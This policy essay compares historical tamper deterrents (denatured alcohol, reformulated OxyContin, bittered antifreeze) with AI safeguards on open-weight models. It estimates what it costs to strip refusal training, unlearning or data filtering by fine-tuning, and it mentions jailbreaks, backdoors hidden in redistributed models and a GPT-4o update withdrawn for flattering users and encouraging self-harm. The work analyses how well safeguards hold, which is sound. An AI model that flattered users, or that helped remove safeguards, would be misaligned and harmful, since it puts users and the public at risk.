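TTB's *Tax Rates*, the American alcohol bureau's tax table, still lists the general rate for spirits as $13.50 per proof gallon, or $25.65 for a gallon of 95 per cent (190-proof) alcohol. A bootlegger who sells renatured alcohol at the price of legal vodka gains that amount on each gallon. The gain could be higher because the states also tax alcohol, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Excise Taxes on Alcoholic Beverages* points out, or lower if the bootlegger has to undercut the shops.

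The bootlegger must buy, process, move and hide every gallon. The purchase price roughly cancels out, since a legal distiller also pays for alcohol. Suppose, using invented figures here and below, that purifying a gallon costs $10, including the alcohol lost, and that moving and hiding it costs another $5. The bootlegger then keeps $10.65 a gallon.

Suppose the equipment costs $50,000 and there is a one in five chance of a $200,000 penalty, for an expected penalty of $40,000. The business then breaks even at $90,000 ÷ $10.65, or about 8,450 gallons. That would fill 154 standard 55-gallon drums, and each additional drum probably raises the risk of getting caught.

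If a denaturant raised the cost of purification from $10 to $21 a gallon, the business would lose money at any volume, because each gallon would cost $26 to process and hide and would bring in only $25.65. A removable additive is therefore enough, as long as removing it and hiding the alcohol cost more than the tax is worth.

If a ban on legal spirits raised the gain to $100 a gallon, however, the original business would break even at about 1,060 gallons, and the $21 denaturant would no longer stop it. Something like this happened in the 1920s, when diverting industrial alcohol became a large trade.

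Cutting the tax would deter people from recovering the alcohol as effectively as making the denaturant harder to remove. American distillers pay a reduced rate of $2.70 on their first 100,000 proof gallons a year. If that rate applied to all spirits, the gain on a gallon of 190-proof alcohol would be only $5.13, so anyone with costs of $15 would lose money. But the government would lose most of the revenue that denaturing is meant to protect.

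### A worked example with a model

For an open-weight model, almost the whole cost is F. Casper and colleagues estimate that the computing may cost only tens of dollars. If it costs $50 and 10,000 people download the result, the computing cost is half a cent per person. A bootlegger, by contrast, would have to purify more alcohol for each additional customer.

A hobbyist might spend the $50 to get an unrestricted model for private use, then upload it for others without needing to recover the money. After that, anyone who can find the file can get the unrestricted model for free. The safeguard therefore has to discourage everyone who might remove it and share the result, and someone who uploads a file anonymously doesn't have a bootlegger's usual reasons for secrecy.

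According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A model also never gets used up. When the US Treasury changed its formula for denatured alcohol, bootleggers had to learn to purify the new mixture, and customers eventually drank whatever remained of the old one. An AI company can make a similar change only while it runs the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

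### How expertise and data change the result

The $50 covers only computing. The table adds invented costs for skilled work and training data.

| Situation | Computing | Expertise | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has published a method that works, and suitable data are public | $50 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| The method needs a specialist for two weeks | $50 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,050 |
| The method needs a team, and experts must write new data | $1,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $301,000 |

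The $200,000 for data is not far-fetched, since the few thousand multiple-choice questions in the WMDP benchmark cost more than that to write.

If undoing a safeguard costs $50, it stops only people who don't care enough to look for a way round it. A cost of $10,050 would discourage most hobbyists, but probably not a business that sells unrestricted models or a group of enthusiasts who share the work. Very few people would pay $301,000, and those who could might not share the result, since a criminal business would want to charge for it and a government might want to keep it secret. Resistance matters most when it raises the cost from around $50 to around $301,000, because that deters the people who would have given the model away.

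Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, but steps are cheap compared with data and specialist labour. A defence that made the attack ten times as long would raise the first total from $50 to $500, but the third by only 3 per cent. A defence that forced the attacker to find new data or hire a specialist would add far more to the cost, even if it added no steps. This is a reason to prefer filtering to most of the safeguards that developers add after pretraining, provided that the removed data are hard to get.

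These costs can also fall quickly. One published method can remove the need for a specialist, and capable AI models may be able to do some of the specialist's work. The cost of undoing a safeguard could fall from $10,050 at release to $50 after a year.

### Whether copying defeats the comparison

A critic could say that this difference makes the older precedents useless. Denaturing works because every gallon is expensive to purify, and a computer file has no equivalent barrier. On this view, once one person removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, everyone can have a copy without them.

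The critic is largely right about determined misusers of open-weight models, but copying still leaves obstacles for everyone else. People have to know that an altered version exists, find it and run it. A model with 120 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary laptop has. They also have to trust a stranger. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify and pass on a model, any one of them can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. The downloader is in much the same position as a drinker in 1927 who couldn't tell what was in the bottle. These obstacles probably stop careless and half-interested people, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

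A second reply, that the attacker has to supply what a filtered model lacks, is true only of the first attacker. Filtering does raise F, and the Deep Ignorance models resisted much more retraining than models with safeguards added later. But it doesn't change c, because once somebody has taught the model the missing subject, that version can spread like any other.

People who put the missing papers in the prompt instead of retraining the model have to keep doing so, though web search could reduce this work. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a subject may be worse at searching for it, as human beginners are, but they know of no direct test of this on large models.

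Misuse can also have a cost per unit, even when the model has none. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practice even if the model is free, whereas someone who wants to send fraudulent messages needs hardly anything else. A cheaply copied model therefore adds more people who could commit fraud than people who could make a biological weapon. Biological weapons could still be the greater concern, because a single success could do far more harm.

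The comparison works better for models on a company's servers. A jailbreak is as easy to copy as a file, but once the company blocks it, misusers have to find another, so they have to keep repeating the work, as bootleggers do.

### OxyContin and the tablet that was hard to crush

People who want to misuse a product can also turn to a substitute. The most thoroughly studied case is OxyContin, a painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each tablet contained a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and released it over 12 hours. Crushing the tablet released the whole dose at once, which made the drug attractive to misuse and easy to overdose on.

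On 5 August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original tablets, and four days later it began shipping only a new version that turned gummy when crushed. The price stayed the same, and the tablets still relieved pain when swallowed whole. Purdue had more than one reason for the change. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* connects the company's renewed interest in abuse-deterrent tablets with tougher federal oversight after 2007, and reports that company officials worried about the FDA's "increasingly risk conservative position".

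The new tablet didn't prevent people from swallowing too many. Websites also published ways of defeating it, but according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018), these took so much time that they may not have been worthwhile for most users. The instructions could be copied for free, but each tablet still had to be defeated separately, which made the tablets closer to alcohol than to an AI model.

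The alteration reduced misuse of OxyContin, as intended. In the national drug survey, misuse fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

### Two studies that linked the new tablet to heroin

Many other things changed around 2010, including state laws on painkillers, so the timing alone proves little. Alpert and colleagues compared states. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where people had misused OxyContin most. Before the new tablet, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island.

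Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had almost the same heroin death rates, which followed the same trend. The rates diverged the year after the new tablet replaced the old one. The study estimates 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point that the new tablet cut OxyContin misuse. A full point is a very large drop. A more realistic drop of a quarter of a point would mean about 39 extra heroin deaths a year in a state of five million people.

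Alpert and colleagues extended the estimate to the whole country and attributed up to 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new tablet. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the changes in heroin deaths and other opioid deaths largely cancelled out. They also found that misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, which is some evidence against the idea that broader policies on painkillers caused it.

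In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point. They fitted one curve to the data before each month and another to the data after it, then looked for the month with the clearest break. Oxycodone prescriptions broke from their upward trend in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that federal officials tracked had a significant downward break at that time, so a general change in prescribing is unlikely to explain the break in oxycodone prescriptions.

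They then divided the states into four groups by whether their earlier oxycodone use and heroin deaths were each above or below the median. They treated earlier heroin deaths as a sign that heroin was easy to buy. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most in the states above the median on both measures. At the estimated rate of increase, the monthly heroin death rate in those states would have doubled in about a year and a half.

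Nationally, Evans and colleagues couldn't rule out a one-for-one exchange of opioid deaths for heroin deaths, but they didn't demonstrate one. Their summary that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death" is therefore too strong. In three of the four groups, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change. The exception was the group with plenty of both oxycodone and heroin, so the new tablet may have saved lives for a time in places where heroin was harder to get.

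Direct evidence from users is more limited. In a survey that Cicero and Ellis published in 2015, about a third of people in treatment for OxyContin misuse said they had replaced it with other drugs, and about 70 per cent of those said they had switched to heroin. Alpert and colleagues put the sample at 153 people, while Evans and colleagues put it at 244. Either way, fewer than 60 people reported switching to heroin, and all of them had entered treatment, so they may not have been typical.

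### The dispute over generic oxycodone

Both studies paid little attention to a closer substitute, the oxycodone tablets sold by companies other than Purdue, which people could still crush. Public records of drug shipments combined all brands, so researchers couldn't see how many people had switched. A court case brought by The Washington Post later led to the release of records for every shipment from 2006 to 2014.

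Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used these records to separate oxycodone sales by brand. OxyContin made up 68 per cent of sales by weight in 2002. Purdue lost its patent rights in 2004, and by 2006 the share had fallen to 18 per cent. OxyContin's share of tablets was about 3 per cent between 2006 and 2012.

They compared metropolitan areas, which let them look at differences within a state. They estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that generic oxycodone replaced 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales in areas where OxyContin misuse had been high. They found no overall effect of the new tablet on deaths from heroin or other opioids. Heroin deaths rose more in areas with more exposure to generic oxycodone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant until 2012.

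Zhang and Guth's best argument is that they got the earlier studies' result when they left generic oxycodone out of their calculations. If people in the same places misused both kinds of tablet, a study that measures only OxyContin will attribute the effects of both to OxyContin. But their measure of generic misuse is indirect, because it relies partly on survey answers about one other brand, Percocet. The rise in heroin deaths could also have started earlier than they found, because a small increase can take a couple of years to stand out from chance differences between areas.

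Later research hasn't settled the matter. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, examined 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia. The shift towards heroin and fentanyl matched the start of the decline in shipments of all opioid tablets, in the third quarter of 2011, somewhat better than it matched the introduction of the new OxyContin a year earlier. When they measured shipments by strength instead of by number of tablets, shipments peaked in late 2012, which matched the shift less well than the OxyContin date did. They acknowledge that their method can't establish cause and that a mostly rural state may not represent the country.

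Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states until 2017 and reached a bleaker conclusion than the early studies. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and in overdose deaths overall. They suggest that the move to illegal drugs helped those markets grow. Their main comparison adjusts for general painkiller misuse but doesn't separate generic oxycodone, so Zhang and Guth's objection applies here too. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation*, found evidence that people switched to other legal opioids as well as to heroin, and both probably happened.

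Judging Purdue's decision depends heavily on how many people made each switch, because a person who moved to generic tablets was probably no worse off than before, while one who moved to heroin faced more danger. Neither side found a clear national fall in overdose deaths. In 2020 an FDA advisory panel concluded that the new tablet appeared to have reduced snorting and injecting, but that the data didn't show fewer overdoses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020).

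One reason may be that the tablet addressed only part of the problem. When Canada debated requiring such tablets, critics pointed out that most opioid deaths there didn't involve people snorting or injecting drugs meant to be swallowed, as *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* recounts.

### Older, unaltered and rival models

A misuser can either undo the alteration or switch to another model, so the cheaper option limits what any safeguard can achieve. Suppose it would cost $301,000 to restore one model's knowledge of virology, but anyone can download a rival model that has the same knowledge and has already had its refusals removed. The first model's safeguard would then add no obstacle for somebody who knows about the rival.

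A misuser may do just as well with an older model from the same company, or with a newer one from a competitor after a wait. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that leading open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a safeguard on a leading closed model delays a misuser who is willing to wait by about that long. The delay can be valuable if software companies use it to fix weaknesses or health agencies use it to prepare.

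Evans and colleagues compared states and found that switching to heroin was most common where heroin was already easy to get. This suggests that developers should gain most from safeguarding an ability that no available model has yet, and least from safeguarding one that dozens of models share. The first release of a dangerous ability therefore matters more than any later one, because it creates the substitute that weakens every later safeguard.

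Alpert and colleagues also distinguish between users who switch products and suppliers who replace what is missing. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin, so it could withdraw the old version everywhere at once and no other company could legally revive it. Yet other companies kept selling crushable oxycodone, and only Purdue made a deterrent version until 2016. The developer of an open-weight model is in a weaker position, because the old version stays in circulation and a competitor can attract customers by promising fewer refusals. A rule covering every developer in a country would address some of this, but it wouldn't cover models from abroad.

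A substitute can also be more dangerous than the original. If a company's chatbot refuses a request, the user may switch to an open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody can see the questions or cut off access. If that model is equally capable, the refusal has only removed the company's chance to notice the misuse. This is a reason for companies to watch for repeated attempts at misuse as well as refuse them.

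People may switch models less often than the opioid evidence suggests. Many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids and would become ill without them, so they had a pressing reason to find something else. A person who idly asks a chatbot about poisons has no such need and may stop, while a group that has spent years planning an attack is more likely to persist. How often people switch therefore depends on who is misusing the model. Researchers have no AI equivalent of the drug surveys and death records that made the OxyContin studies possible.

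### The cases side by side

The evidence about these alterations also varies widely. The Prohibition figures come largely from the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, which had no power to subpoena witnesses or put them under oath, although everyone it asked gave a statement. Researchers can test AI safeguards far more directly, by attacking them and measuring the result. But those tests measure what a model can do, whereas the studies of alcohol, antifreeze and opioids were at least attempts to measure what happened to people.

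| Case | Intended misuser | Alteration | Cost to legitimate users | Cost of undoing | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured alcohol | Tax evaders and drinkers | Foul or toxic additives | Permits, paperwork and some unsuitable formulas | Recurs with every gallon | Long experience, but no good measure of fraud |
| Industrial alcohol under Prohibition | Bootleggers | More poisonous additives | Inspections, quotas and unfair competition | Recurred with every gallon, but high prices covered it | Rough estimates of diversion and no reliable count of deaths |
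| Odorized gas | None, since the aim is to prevent accidents | Strong smell | Small, apart from false alarms and sulfur in fuel cells | Matters little, because few people want to | Good for noticing leaks, with no sound count of lives saved |
| Bittered antifreeze | Mainly children and pets, by accident | Bitter taste | Under three cents a gallon | None for someone willing to swallow it | Good taste trials, but poison records show no clear benefit |
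| Reformulated OxyContin | People who crushed tablets | Tablet that is hard to crush | Little for patients who swallow it whole | Time for every tablet, with easier substitutes | Strong on reduced OxyContin misuse, disputed on heroin |
| Refusal training | Mostly casual misusers | Model declines harmful requests | Some refusals of harmless requests | Tens of dollars of computing once, then free copies | Many tampering tests, little on actual harm |
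| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | People who use jailbreaks or fine-tuning | Suppressed or weakened knowledge | Loss of related knowledge and sometimes general ability | Usually modest and paid once | Many tests, mostly on small models, with weaker results from outsiders |
| Filtered training data | People who fine-tune the model | Knowledge that the model never learned | Gaps in neighbouring science | Under $100 of computing by one estimate, plus data and skill, paid once | Good controlled experiments on small models |
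| Removable modules | Customers without approval | Sensitive knowledge kept in a separate part | Identity checks and delays | Unknown for heavy tampering, almost nothing if the module leaks | Early experiments only |
| Watermarks on AI output | People who pass off AI content as genuine | Hidden pattern | Almost none | Low when the weights are public | Removal is well documented, the effect on deception is not |
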